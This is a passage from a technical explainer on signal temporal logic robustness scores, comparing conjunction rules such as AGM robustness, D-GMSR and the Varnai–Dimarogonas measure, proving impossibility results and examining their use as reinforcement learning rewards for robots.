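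If ε is small enough to ignore and all weights are 1, a satisfied conjunction gets the geometric mean of its scores, and a violated one gets minus the power mean of order 2p of its violations. D-GMSR then nearly matches generalized-mean robustness of orders 0 and 2p. At p = 1, A scores 0.1, B −0.029 and C 0.330. The violation mean at p = 1 is a root mean square, so a conjunction with scores (−0.2, 0.5) gets −0.141 and one with (−0.1, −0.1) gets −0.1, whereas AGM robustness tied them. The run with one serious collision in 100 steps now scores −0.05, below the −0.01 of the run that grazes the obstacle throughout.

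Integer weights may seem restrictive, but a weight of 3 has exactly the same effect as writing the conjunct three times.

### Where D-GMSR directs the gradient

With equal weights and ε ignored, the derivatives for "and" are:

- satisfied: h/(m × yᵢ)
- violated, for a conjunct with a negative score: |yᵢ|^(2p−1)/(m × |h|^(2p−1))
- violated, for a conjunct with a positive score: 0

In a satisfied conjunction, each conjunct's share of the gradient is inversely proportional to its score. For C, the goal gets 75% of the gradient, which is between the 42% it gets under AGM robustness and the 100% it gets under the minimum. The other two conjuncts get 12.5% each.

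In a violated conjunction at p = 1, the gradient is proportional to the size of the violation. In a test with five conjuncts, Uzun and colleagues found that all the negative scores rose together and levelled out at zero, regardless of their starting values. This happens because each score rises at a rate proportional to its distance from zero, so all the distances shrink by the same fraction.

When an "or" or "eventually" is violated, each option gets a share in inverse proportion to its shortfall, so the option closest to success gets the largest share. This fixed the vehicle path that had never entered the circle, because positions other than the second were also drawn towards the circle, and one of them reached it.

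Once an option succeeds, the failing ones get no gradient, and among several successful options the best gets the most. The score of a satisfied "eventually" is still an average, however, so D-GMSR also gives a higher score when the requirement holds for longer. Raising p weakens this effect. The table shows an "eventually" over four steps in which the requirement scores 0.5 at some steps and fails at the rest.

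| Successful steps | Exact | AGM | D-GMSR, p = 1 | D-GMSR, p = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.354 | 0.483 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.467 |

The parameter p affects only satisfied "or", violated "and", and their timed counterparts. The score of a satisfied "and" is the geometric mean at any p, so it never approaches the margin.

Uzun and colleagues compare D-GMSR with exact robustness, AGM robustness and two smooth approximations, and list it as the only measure that is smooth, sound, complete and free of both locality and masking. However, D-GMSR still masks satisfied conjuncts while another conjunct is violated.

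### What the smoothness costs

The derivative is continuous, but it changes extremely fast close to the boundary. For two conjuncts with scores of 1 and a, and ε set to 10⁻⁸, the slope with respect to a is 5 at a = 0.01 and 50 at a = 0.0001. It peaks at about 3,100 when a is roughly 10⁻⁸, then drops to zero at a = 0. The combined score therefore climbs very steeply where AGM robustness jumps. A larger ε makes the climb gentler but moves the scores further from the two means.

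The whole gradient vanishes wherever the lowest score is exactly zero, because the product and the sum are both flat there. This matters if a solver minimises an objective while keeping the score at or above zero, since the optimal plan often lies exactly on the boundary. The usual conditions for recognising an optimum assume that an active constraint, one that holds with equality, has a non-zero gradient. On the violated side, the flat region is about one ten-thousandth wide at this ε, so tightening every predicate by slightly more than that should absorb the resulting error.

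Long products can also round to zero. If a requirement scores 0.1 at each of 200 steps, the product of the squared scores is 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which is too small for double-precision arithmetic to represent. A program that evaluates the formula literally would then return −0.0001 for a successful trajectory. Computing with logarithms avoids this.

### Maximising an average among successful plans

A score with the correct sign can serve as both the objective and the test of success. Mehdipour and colleagues choose the control inputs that maximise the AGM score η, subject to η > 0. Their search starts from a random sequence of inputs, which may violate the formula, and follows the gradient for at most 300 iterations. Raising a negative score moves the search towards a satisfying plan, and raising a positive one improves that plan, so the search does not need the separate first stage that cumulative robustness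 required.

The constraint is redundant if the solver finds the true maximum, because if any plan satisfies the formula with a positive score, so does the highest-scoring plan. The constraint matters once the objective includes a cost. Mehdipour and colleagues also propose maximising η − λ × cost, still subject to η > 0, where λ weights control effort. Suppose λ is 0.5. A plan with a score of 0.2 and a cost of 1 totals −0.3, while staying put, with a score of −0.1 and no cost, totals −0.1. Without the constraint, the robot would not move. Their experiments set λ to zero, so they did not test this trade-off.

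The constraint excludes failures, but maximising the average can still select a fragile success. Given A, B, C and D, maximising the AGM score subject to η > 0 selects D, which has the smallest margin of the three successful trajectories. Raising the threshold to η ≥ 0.5 makes the choice worse, because it rejects C and still accepts D. Maximising the geometric mean without the added 1 selects C here, but it can also select a plan with a smaller margin if the other requirements score high enough.

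As with discrete average space robustness, the designer can add a constraint on the margin. If the margin must be at least 0.05, D is excluded and either average selects C over A. For "and" and "always", the solver can constrain each predicate value directly. For "or" and "eventually", it can use a smooth underestimate such as sparsemax.

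## Can one conjunction rule have every desirable property?

AGM robustness jumps at the boundary between success and failure, and the gradient of D-GMSR vanishes there. Varnai and Dimarogonas studied whether a better formula could avoid such defects. They listed six properties that would help a learner and proved that no rule for "and" can combine them with everything else a designer might want. They also constructed a rule that has all six, but satisfying one requirement better sometimes lowers its score.

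### The six properties

| Property | What it requires | Why a learner would want it | Minimum | AGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | the score is at least 0 if and only if the formula holds | the reward shows whether the task is done | yes | yes |
| Idempotence and commutativity | conjuncts that all score a combine to a, and their order has no effect | extra conjuncts do not shift the scale of the reward | yes | yes |
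| Weak smoothness | the score is continuous, and so is its gradient wherever a single conjunct is lowest | small steps have predictable effects, even where the verdict changes | listed as no | no |
| Shadow-lifting | when all conjuncts have the same non-zero score, the derivative with respect to each is positive | progress on one requirement shows at once | no | yes |
| Min/max boundedness | the score lies between the lowest and highest conjunct | nested formulas stay on the scale of their parts | yes | yes |
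| Scale-invariance | multiplying every conjunct by the same non-negative number multiplies the score by it | the rule works the same way for scores near 0.01 and near 100 | yes | no |

Soundness in this list covers both directions, so it means sign preservation. The minimum's entry for weak smoothness comes from Varnai and Dimarogonas, although the minimum meets their definition, as explained earlier. AGM robustness fails weak smoothness because of the jump. It also fails scale-invariance. Halving all of trajectory C's scores should halve its AGM score from 0.412 to 0.206, but the result is 0.211.

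The AGM formula in their paper contains a misprint. For a violated conjunction, it averages the positive scores instead of the negative ones, which would give trajectory B a score of 0.6 even though B's robot misses the goal.

### Why sign, idempotence and smoothness conflict

The first impossibility result is that no rule can be sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere. The proof uses only two conjuncts. Let A(a, b) be the score of a conjunction whose conjuncts have scores a and b.

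1. Hold b at some positive value and let a rise to zero. While a is negative, soundness makes the score negative. When a reaches zero, soundness makes the score at least zero. A continuous score cannot jump, so A(0, b) = 0.
2. This holds for every positive b. Starting from (0, 0), raising b alone therefore leaves the score at zero, and the derivative with respect to b is zero. The same argument applies to a.
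3. If a function is smooth, the effect of a small change in both inputs is the sum of the two separate effects, apart from an error much smaller than the change itself. Both effects are zero, so A(ε, ε) must be much smaller than ε.
4. Idempotence requires A(ε, ε) = ε, which is a contradiction.

The contradiction arises only where both conjuncts are exactly zero, and a rule can still be smooth at ties between non-zero scores. If all n conjuncts have the same score and each rises by ε, idempotence requires the total to rise by ε. If a commutative rule is smooth at that point, its derivatives with respect to the conjuncts are equal, so each is 1/n. Varnai and Dimarogonas conclude that such a rule has shadow-lifting. The minimum lacks it because it is not smooth at ties.

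Every score for "and" described so far lacks at least one of the three conflicting properties. The minimum and AGM robustness are sound and idempotent but not smooth. The arithmetic mean is idempotent and smooth but not sound, because it gives some violations a positive score. Log-sum-exp is smooth but neither sound in this two-way sense nor idempotent, since it turned A's three scores of 0.1 into −0.010 at β = 10.

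D-GMSR keeps soundness and smoothness and gives up idempotence. With unit weights, the formula of Uzun and colleagues gives two conjuncts with the same non-negative score y a combined score of

(ε² + y⁴)^(1/4) − ε^(1/2)

Idempotence would require this to equal y. At their setting of ε = 10⁻⁸, the difference is negligible for ordinary scores but not near zero:

| Score of both conjuncts | D-GMSR |
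|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0999 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000019 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0000000025 |

Near zero, the score grows as the fourth power of y, so its slope at y = 0 is zero. The second step of the proof shows that every sound and smooth rule must have zero slope where both conjuncts are zero. Setting ε to zero would restore idempotence, but would make the score the geometric mean of the two conjuncts, which is not smooth where both are zero.

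D-GMSR is also flat where only one conjunct is zero and the others are positive, though the theorem does not require this flatness. Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that a rule with the first three properties and min/max boundedness has a slope of exactly 1 with respect to the zero conjunct at such points. Their result does not apply to D-GMSR, which is neither idempotent nor min/max bounded. In the first row of the table, for example, its score is slightly below both conjuncts. A solver using a rule with those four properties would keep its gradient at these points.

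### Brackets change the reward

In logic, "(p and q) and r" and "p and (q and r)" are the same requirement. A conjunction rule is *associative* if it also gives them the same score. The minimum is associative, but AGM robustness is not. Trajectory C, which scores 0.1 for the goal and 0.6 each for the obstacle and the battery, is a counterexample.

| Formula | Weights of goal, obstacle and battery | AGM score of C |
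|---|---|---|
| goal and obstacle and battery | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.412 |
| (goal and obstacle) and battery | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.457 |
| goal and (obstacle and battery) | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.327 |

When conjuncts are averaged, brackets implicitly weight them. In the second row, the goal and the obstacle each get a quarter of the weight, and the battery gets half. If a program reads a list of ten conjuncts as nested pairs from left to right, the last gets half the weight and the first gets 1/512.

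Changing the brackets can also reverse which trajectory a learner prefers. Suppose another trajectory scores (0.3, 0.3, 0.6). Without brackets, its AGM score is 0.393, which is lower than C's. Grouping the obstacle and battery gives it 0.369 and C 0.327, so the learner would now prefer it to C.

Timed operators have the same problem. "Always from step 0 to step 19" means the same as "now, and always from step 1 to step 19", but in the second version step 0 carries half the weight instead of a twentieth.

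Varnai and Dimarogonas show that a better average would not solve this. Suppose a rule is associative and idempotent, and compare two conjunctions whose scores are slightly different:

- A(1, 1, 1 + ε) = A(A(1, 1), 1 + ε) = A(1, 1 + ε)
- A(1, 1 + ε, 1 + ε) = A(1, A(1 + ε, 1 + ε)) = A(1, 1 + ε)

The results are equal, although the first conjunction has one conjunct above 1 and the second has two. With shadow-lifting, each improvement adds a positive amount, so if the rule is smooth at this tie, the second improvement must raise the score further.

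They describe this as a conflict between shadow-lifting and associativity, but the argument also uses idempotence to replace A(1, 1) with 1. The conflict is therefore among three properties, as Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) state in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*. Any two are compatible. The minimum is idempotent and associative, AGM robustness is idempotent and has shadow-lifting, and log-sum-exp with a single β is associative and has shadow-lifting.

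Affeldt and colleagues study *differentiable logics*, which turn requirements on a neural network into a quantity that training can optimise. Two of these logics are also not idempotent. In product logic, scores run from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and conjunction multiplies them. In DL2, a satisfied comparison scores 0, a violated one scores a negative number, and conjunction adds the scores. No DL2 score is positive, so nothing can offset a violation. But DL2 would score trajectories A and C both 0, and listing a violated requirement twice would double its penalty.

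Idempotence alone does not guarantee that repeating a conjunct leaves the score unchanged, because it applies only when all the conjuncts have equal scores. AGM robustness is idempotent, yet listing the battery requirement twice raises C's score. If the rule is also associative, repeating a conjunct has no effect, since A(a, b, b) equals A(a, A(b, b)), which is A(a, b). With any other rule, a designer can remove duplicates and unnecessary brackets before computing the reward. This makes the result reproducible, but the designer still has to decide whether three safety limits should count as three requirements or one.

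### Why a better trajectory can get a lower score

A rule is *monotone* if the total never falls when one conjunct's score rises. Varnai and Dimarogonas show that no rule with all six listed properties can also be monotone. The argument combines several of their results and again needs only two conjuncts.

1. Fix one conjunct at 1 and let the other, a, be close to zero. Boundedness puts the total at or above the lower score, a. If a is negative, the total lies between a and 0, so dividing it by a gives at most 1. If a is positive, the same division gives at least 1. Weak smoothness requires the slopes on the two sides to agree, so the slope at zero is 1 and A(a, 1) is approximately a.
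2. Now fix one conjunct at −1 and let the other be a large number k. By scale-invariance, A(−1, k) = k × A(−1/k, 1). Since −1/k is close to zero, A(−1/k, 1) is approximately −1/k, and the total approaches −1 as k grows.
3. When both conjuncts are −1, idempotence gives a total of −1. Shadow-lifting requires the total to rise above −1 when one of them improves slightly.

As the second conjunct improves from −1 towards infinity, the total rises from −1 and then returns towards −1, so it must fall at some point.

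### A rule with all six properties

The measure that Varnai and Dimarogonas propose has this shape. Let aₘᵢₙ be the lowest of the scores a₁, …, aₙ, and let dᵢ = (aᵢ − aₘᵢₙ)/aₘᵢₙ be the relative distance of each score from the lowest. A positive parameter ν sets how closely the measure follows the minimum. The score is:

- if aₘᵢₙ > 0: the sum of all aᵢ × e^(−νdᵢ), divided by the sum of all e^(−νdᵢ)
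- if aₘᵢₙ < 0: the sum of all aₘᵢₙ × e^(dᵢ) × e^(νdᵢ), divided by the sum of all e^(νdᵢ)
- if aₘᵢₙ = 0: zero

The first case is a weighted average that gives the lowest conjunct the most weight. The second replaces each score with aₘᵢₙ × e^(dᵢ) before averaging, so that positive scores can't offset a violation. Each replacement is negative and lies between aₘᵢₙ and the original score, so the average is negative too. Dividing by aₘᵢₙ in the definition of dᵢ makes the measure scale-invariant.

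The table fixes one conjunct at −1 and improves the other, with ν = 3.

| Second conjunct | Minimum | AGM | Varnai and Dimarogonas, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.63 | −1 | −0.815 | −0.923 |
| −0.5 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.928 |
| 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.970 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.998 |

The combined score peaks when the second requirement's score is about −0.63, which is still a violation. A trajectory that fails both requirements, with scores of −1 and −0.63, therefore ranks above one that fails only the first and meets the second comfortably. Both combined scores are negative, so both trajectories are correctly classed as failing, but the ranking is hard to justify.

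The effect on a gradient-based optimiser is milder than the ranking suggests. At scores of (−1, 0), the derivative is 0.97 for the first conjunct and −0.07 for the second, so the optimiser mainly reduces the worse violation. Varnai and Dimarogonas consider it useful to reward small increases more than very large ones, because this encourages all the conjuncts to rise roughly together. A learner that compares sampled trajectories would still sometimes favour the worse one, though in this example the score never differs from the minimum by more than 0.08.

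The same thing happens when the formula holds. Trajectory A scores 0.1 on all three conjuncts, and its robot comes within 1.5 metres of the obstacle. If only this clearance increases, the total rises from 0.1 to about 0.105 at 1.7 metres and then falls back towards 0.1. A robot that keeps 4 metres away therefore scores almost the same as one that keeps 1.5 metres away.

At ν = 3, trajectory C's total exceeds 0.1 by less than a millionth, so A and C are practically tied, as they are under the minimum. Shadow-lifting does not prevent this near-tie because it applies only where all the conjuncts are equal, and C's obstacle and battery scores are six times its goal score. Lowering ν to 0.5 raises C's total to 0.171 without making any sign wrong. With log-sum-exp, by contrast, a low β put B above the two successful trajectories.

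The measure is not associative either. The scores (0.3, 0.3, 0.6) give 0.307 without brackets and 0.314 when the first two are grouped.

### Giving up scale-invariance

Scale-invariance is probably the easiest of the six properties to give up. It is useful when nobody knows the size of the scores in advance, but normalising them to between −1 and 1 already solves that problem. It also applies only when all the conjuncts are rescaled by the same factor, so it does not help when one distance changes from metres to centimetres and the battery level stays in per cent.

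Without scale-invariance, a monotone rule can have the other five properties. For two conjuncts with scores between −1 and 1, let a be the lower score and g the gap to the higher one. One such rule is

a + (a²/4) × tanh(2g/a²)

with a total of 0 when a is 0. The function tanh rises smoothly from 0 towards 1, so the lower score gets a bonus that grows with the gap but never exceeds a²/4. This bonus is too small to change the sign. With one conjunct at −1, the total is −0.81 when the other is −0.5, −0.76 when it is 0 and −0.75 when it is 1, so it keeps rising.

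This rule shows that the combination is possible, but the rule would make a poor reward. Scores of 0.1 and 0.6 give only 0.1025, so the higher score is still almost completely masked. Neither monotonicity nor shadow-lifting guarantees that a learner will detect improvements when the scores are not tied.

### Computer-checked proofs

The properties of the Varnai–Dimarogonas measure involve several cases and limits, so errors are easy to miss. In *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2024) checked some of these properties with Coq, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. They compared six logics, including product logic, DL2 and one based on this measure. Their Coq code is about 4,300 lines long, with nearly a quarter of those lines in the file for the measure.

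The Coq proofs confirm that the measure is commutative and idempotent and that it has shadow-lifting, since its derivative with respect to each conjunct is 1/n when all n are equal. The shadow-lifting proof requires L'Hôpital's rule for its limits, and the team had to add the rule to Coq's mathematical library. They left weak smoothness and scale-invariance to future work, so the proofs cover only part of the claim that the measure has all six properties.

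Affeldt and colleagues present the case of a negative lowest score as new, saying that Varnai and Dimarogonas treated only the positive case. In the longer version of the original paper, however, Varnai and Dimarogonas write out the negative case and say that the positive case follows the same pattern. Together, the two works cover both cases.

The published Coq statement for the negative case has a limitation of its own. It assumes that the common score p is positive, although the measure uses that formula only when the lowest score is negative. The result does hold for negative p. If one of n equal scores rises by a small amount h, the formula gives

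p × (n − 1 + e^((1+ν)h/p)) / (n − 1 + e^(νh/p))

For small h this is approximately p + h/n, so the derivative is 1/n. A small decrease gives the same derivative.

*Logic of Differentiable Logics* (2023), an earlier pen-and-paper comparison, judged soundness against the rules of a formal proof system and listed the logic based on this measure as the only one that was not sound. Affeldt and colleagues instead checked whether the score agrees with the formula's truth value, and proved that it does for formulas without negation. The result fails with negation because a formula that scores exactly 0 gets the same score as its negation. Exact robustness has the same problem.

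They also suggest generalising shadow-lifting by dropping the condition that all conjuncts be equal. The Varnai–Dimarogonas measure would fail this stronger test, since its derivative with respect to a conjunct can be negative. AGM robustness and D-GMSR would fail it too, because their derivatives with respect to a satisfied conjunct are zero while another conjunct is violated.

Affeldt and colleagues (2026) prove that the measure approaches the minimum as ν grows. In the limit it becomes associative and loses shadow-lifting. The derivative at a tie is 1/n for every finite ν, but the range over which an improvement helps shrinks as ν grows. For two conjuncts that both score 0.1, raising one adds at most 0.009 to the total at ν = 3 and at most 0.0003 at ν = 100.

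The 2026 paper also compares the logics with *residuated lattices*, algebraic structures logicians use to study reasoning with degrees of truth. Their axioms require associativity, so the measure violates them at every finite ν, while its limit satisfies them. Affeldt and colleagues give sound proof rules for the limit and for DL2, but argue that the finite version is unlikely to have a proof system of the same standard kind.

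They regard product logic and DL2 as the most promising candidates for combining this algebra with shadow-lifting and sound proof rules. A drawback of both is that repeating a requirement makes it stronger. DL2 also gives every successful trajectory the same score, so an STL reward based on it doesn't encourage a learner to improve its margin after satisfying the formula.

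## What happens when robustness is used as a reinforcement learning reward?

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms maximise an expected sum of rewards, with one reward for each step. Exact robustness is a single number for the whole run, usually determined by a single moment. To use it as a reward, a designer has to give it at the end of the run or convert it into step rewards. Step rewards are added up over time, so the objective includes a sum (or an average) even if the robustness score uses only minimum and maximum. The objective also averages over runs, because it is an expected value.

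### Memory and timing

*Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the mismatch with the formula "at some time up to T, x > 3". Suppose the agent is at x = 2 and has not yet entered the region. With one step left, it must head straight there, but with many steps left, it can go elsewhere first. The right action therefore depends on the remaining time as well as the state. If the agent must stay in the region for ten steps, the right action also depends on how long it has already been there.

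Q-learning estimates the future reward of each action in each state, so it cannot directly handle a *non-Markovian* reward, which depends on earlier states as well as the current one. The usual remedy is to add the missing information to the state.

Aksaray and colleagues add the recent history to the state. In one of their tasks, a robot on a grid of 16 cells must visit two regions in every window of three time points, so each state is a sequence of three positions. The robot can only move to neighbouring cells or stay put, which leaves 676 possible sequences. If the window covered 11 time points, there would be over 3 billion. Later designs replace the history with something smaller, such as a clock and a few flags.

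A separate problem is that a run's exact robustness is generally unknown until the run ends, because a later step can still change the minimum or maximum. If the reward comes only at the end of a 200-step run, the algorithm has to determine which of the 200 actions contributed to it.

### Masking without derivatives

Many newer designs use *proximal policy optimization* (PPO). This algorithm samples runs under the current policy, estimates whether each action led to a higher or lower return than expected, and makes the better actions more likely. It does not differentiate the reward, so masking appears as equal returns. Trajectories A and C both get 0.1 under the minimum, so the update does not favour the actions that gave C its extra clearance and charge.

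Random variation between runs can soften this effect. Suppose the three conjunct scores are independent and normally distributed around C's values of (0.1, 0.6, 0.6). In some runs, the obstacle score will be the lowest. If a policy change raises a conjunct's average score without changing its spread, the expected minimum rises in proportion to the share of runs in which that conjunct is lowest.

With a standard deviation of 0.3, the goal score is lowest in about 80% of runs and each of the other scores in about 10%, so more clearance raises the average return slightly. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the goal score is lowest in over 99.9% of runs, so it almost always masks the others.

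Sampling therefore has an effect similar to a low β in log-sum-exp, but it is harder to control. Policies usually become less random during training, so masking tends to come back later on. Sampling also doesn't help if the lowest conjunct stays far below the others. For example, if no sampled run gets near a distant goal, the goal score determines every return, however much the clearance varies.

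Some defects of the alternative scores matter less in reinforcement learning than in gradient-based control. The vanishing gradient of D-GMSR does not affect a learner that does not compute that gradient. The jump in AGM robustness can act as a bonus for success, but it also makes returns noisier, and a neural network that predicts returns has to fit the jump.

Non-monotonicity, wrong signs and dependence on how a formula is bracketed remain problems. Each can give the worse of two runs the higher score, and the update then discourages the better behaviour.

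### A correct sign does not make a reliable policy

Suppose a steady policy has a robustness of 0.1 in every run, while a risky policy has a robustness of 1 with probability 0.6 and −0.5 with probability 0.4. The risky policy's expected robustness is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. An algorithm that maximises expected robustness therefore chooses the risky policy, even though it fails in 40% of runs and the steady policy never fails.

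Every individual score in this example has the correct sign. Soundness applies to each trajectory separately, so large successes can still offset failures in other runs. The exact minimum has this problem too. If no score can exceed 1, an expected score of 0.4 guarantees only that at least 40% of runs succeed, because failures contribute at most zero to the average.

An averaged score can make the problem worse by giving narrow successes large values. Trajectory D, which barely reaches the goal, has an AGM score of 0.539, and B, which misses it, has −0.017. A policy that produces D and B half the time each has an expected AGM score of 0.261, compared with 0.1 for a policy that always produces A. The expected exact robustness of these two policies is −0.02 and 0.1 respectively, which reverses their ranking.

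One alternative is to give every successful run 1 and every failed run 0, so that the learner maximises the probability of satisfaction. The steady policy then scores 1 and the risky policy 0.6. Another is to add a fixed bonus for success to the robustness score. In the first example, any bonus above 0.75 gives the steady policy the higher expected score. Capping positive scores also works. A cap of 0.1 lowers the risky policy's expected score to −0.14, but the learner gets no extra reward for margins above the cap.

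A pure success reward gives all failures the same score. Early in training, when almost every run fails, it therefore rarely distinguishes better runs from worse ones.

### Adding exponentials over time

Aksaray and colleagues tested both objectives. Their method handles formulas of the form "always φ" or "eventually φ", where φ looks only a limited time ahead. They start from log-sum-exp, which approximates a maximum by the logarithm of a sum, and drop the logarithm. What remains is a sum over time, which Q-learning can maximise. If r is the exact robustness of φ over the recent history, the reward at each step is:

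- for "eventually φ": e^(βr)
- for "always φ": −e^(−βr)

Only the outermost timed operator becomes a sum, so any conjuncts inside φ still combine through the minimum and can mask one another. At β = 50, the value used in the experiments, the sum closely follows the best or worst step. For "eventually", staying at the peak for twice as long has only the same effect as raising the peak by 0.014.

Aksaray and colleagues state that the resulting policy loses at most (log n)/β in expected robustness over n steps, apart from a correction for discounting. Their proof assumes that the policy with the highest expected sum also has the highest expected logarithm of the sum. This is true when each policy's outcome is deterministic, but it can fail when outcomes are random.

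Suppose an "eventually" task offers two policies. One always reaches a peak robustness of 0.5. The other reaches a robustness of 1 in 1% of runs and stays at −1 in the rest. At β = 50, the rare success gives a reward of e^50, so the second policy's expected reward is about 5 × 10^19. Each step at 0.5 gives only about 7 × 10^10. Q-learning would therefore choose a policy with an expected robustness of −0.98 over one with 0.5, a loss far larger than the stated bound.

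For "always", the exponential has the opposite effect, encouraging caution instead of risk-taking. The worst runs dominate the expected reward, so the steady policy from the earlier example would easily beat the risky one.

To maximise the probability of satisfaction, Aksaray and colleagues replace r with 1 if φ holds and 0 if it does not. This reward doesn't quite measure the probability either. For "always" at β = 50, a good step adds almost 0 and a bad step adds −1, so the total is minus the number of bad steps. A policy with one bad step in 30% of runs therefore averages −0.3 and scores higher than a policy with ten bad steps in 5% of runs, which averages −0.5 but satisfies the formula more often.

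They compared the two rewards on small grids where the robot's intended move succeeded 93% of the time.

| Task | Reward used in training | Mean exact robustness | Runs that satisfied the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| reach a corner region within 7 steps | satisfaction | 0.523 | 99.9% |
| reach a corner region within 7 steps | robustness | 1.497 | 100% |
| keep visiting two regions | satisfaction | 0.084 | 73.2% |
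| keep visiting two regions | robustness | 0.422 | 93.6% |

In the second task, rewarding robustness produced more successes than rewarding success itself. Aksaray and colleagues attribute this to partial credit, since a run that nearly visits both regions on time scores higher than one that wanders. Without partial credit, Q-learning searches almost at random until it first satisfies the requirement.

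The result is consistent with the example of the steady and risky policies. Each region in the second task is a single cell, and the robot's position is always the centre of a cell, so every successful run scores exactly 0.5. A policy therefore couldn't make up for extra failures with unusually high scores on its successful runs.

The experiments may also be better evidence about early learning than about the final policies. The convergence theorem for Q-learning requires learning rates whose sum is infinite. The experiments used a rate of 0.95^k in episode k, and these rates sum to only 19. By episode 100, each update corrected less than 1% of the error in an estimate, although training continued for 1,700 or 2,000 episodes. If the rate had decayed more slowly, a success reward might have caught up.

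### One reward at the end

Li and colleagues avoid summing over time because their algorithm weights each whole trajectory by its final robustness. It keeps the minimum and maximum within each trajectory and averages only across sampled trajectories.

They defend the minimum because it focuses learning on bottlenecks. A robot that is well clear of the toaster gets no extra reward for moving further away, so it can work on reaching the slot or timing the gripper. A weighted sum keeps rewarding extra clearance unless the designer finds coefficients that prevent it. In this view, masking is useful as long as the scores have comparable scales.

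Li and colleagues compared robustness with two handmade rewards in simulation. One gave fixed amounts for reaching goals and hitting obstacles, and the other was a weighted sum of distances with coefficients chosen by a grid search. Because the handmade rewards were available at every step, they also tested those rewards with a step-based version of the algorithm that can credit individual actions.

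In the simpler task, where an arm had to reach one goal and avoid two obstacles, the tuned distance reward did about as well as robustness. In the harder task, the arm had to visit three goals in order and avoid three obstacles over 500 steps. Robustness did considerably better there, even though the arm received that reward only at the end. The fixed rewards were too rare to produce a useful policy.

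The comparison measured performance by exact robustness for all the rewards, which favours the policy trained on it. The test on the Baxter robot used a more neutral measure, whether the robot placed the toast successfully. After 80 updates with 10 trajectories each, the policy trained on robustness succeeded in all 10 trials. The policy trained on a handmade reward failed because it never learned when to open the gripper. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%.

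These results show that the exact minimum can work as a reward, but not whether an averaged score would have worked better, since the experiments included no other robustness score.

### Scoring a window of the run

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, object that a single final score gives the same credit to every state in the run. Their alternative scores short segments while the run is still in progress:

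1. Record the latest segment of the trajectory, for example 15 steps.
2. Remove the outermost "always" or "eventually" from the formula, which leaves φ.
3. For each step in the segment, compute the robustness of φ from that step to the end of the segment.
4. Use these numbers as the rewards for the corresponding steps.

The agent then maximises the discounted sum of the rewards. "Always φ" and "eventually φ" get the same step rewards, although "always" requires φ to hold throughout and "eventually" requires it only once. The sum replaces both operators, so high rewards at many steps can make up for a low reward at another.

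Discounting also reduces the penalty for late violations. With their discount factor of 0.95, a violation 50 steps ahead has 8% of the weight of an immediate one, whereas exact robustness weights both equally.

Their first test was the cart-pole problem, where an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The usual reward of 1 for each successful step allows the cart to drift slowly towards the edge. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh instead required the pole to stay within 2 degrees of vertical and the cart to stay near the centre and repeatedly come almost to rest. They used the filtering semantics of Rodionova and colleagues, with a product for "and", so a step earns nothing if any conjunct scores zero, however high the others score. The agent trained on this reward reached longer balancing times much earlier in training than with the usual reward.

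The second test used a simulated quadrotor that had to come within 5 centimetres of a goal in 5 seconds while keeping its angular velocity low. Its reward used the ordinary minimum for "and". The segment contained 100 steps of 5 milliseconds each, so it covered only half a second of the 5 seconds allowed. A drone that was on schedule but still a second away from the goal would get a negative reward. The reward can still push the drone towards the goal, but it is stricter than the formula.

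Balakrishnan and Deshmukh report that agents learn faster with a robustness reward than with a handmade one. However, their quadrotor graph shows normalised returns, and each agent's return comes from its own reward function, so the heights of the two curves are hard to compare. They also report that training can become erratic when the variables in a formula have different scales, since the conjunct with the largest numbers can determine the minimum whenever it is violated.

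### Turning conjuncts into separate rewards

A more recent method, *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025), drops the minimum from most of the training signal. It splits a formula into regions to reach and regions to avoid, then chooses a time for each visit. For "reach A and reach B within 160 steps", it might choose step 35 for A and step 120 for B. A PPO agent then learns to follow such schedules. The network that predicts the agent's returns also helps find promising schedules.

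Once the schedule is fixed, the agent always has a current subgoal, so it can receive a reward at every step. The reward adds up these terms:

- the robustness of the current subgoal's predicate, multiplied by 0.5
- 20 for completing a subgoal
- 20 for completing all subgoals without a violation
- a penalty, usually 3, for each step after an avoidance requirement has failed

The agent also gets the exact robustness of the whole formula at the final step. The state includes the time, the number of completed subgoals and flags that record violations, so it doesn't need to contain the whole history.

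Adding the terms removes masking between the current subgoal and the avoidance requirements, since each affects the return separately. It also lets a gain on one term offset a violation of another. If the robot completes a subgoal by cutting through a forbidden region five steps before the end, the bonus of 20 exceeds the 15 in penalties. The success bonus counteracts this incentive when a safe alternative exists, but when the agent can't complete the task safely, the shortcut may still earn a higher return.

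Meng and colleagues tested the method on 10 formulas in each of five simulated environments. It succeeded in 86.5% of tests with a quadrotor and 61.6% with a four-legged robot, where most of the other methods stayed below 10%. With a simple point mass, the history-based method of Aksaray and colleagues reached 84.1%, close to the new method's 87.5%. The comparison favored the other methods, because they had ten attempts from each starting state and kept the trajectory with the highest robustness, while the new method had only one attempt.

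They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table shows results for the point mass.

| Information added to the state | Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| time and flags | final robustness only | 11.7% |
| time and flags | final robustness and violation penalty | 46.9% |
| time and flags | final robustness, violation penalty and distance to subgoal | 84.6% |
| time only | final robustness, violation penalty and distance to subgoal | 47.5% |
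| nothing | final robustness, violation penalty and distance to subgoal | 11.4% |
| everything | all terms | 89.0% |

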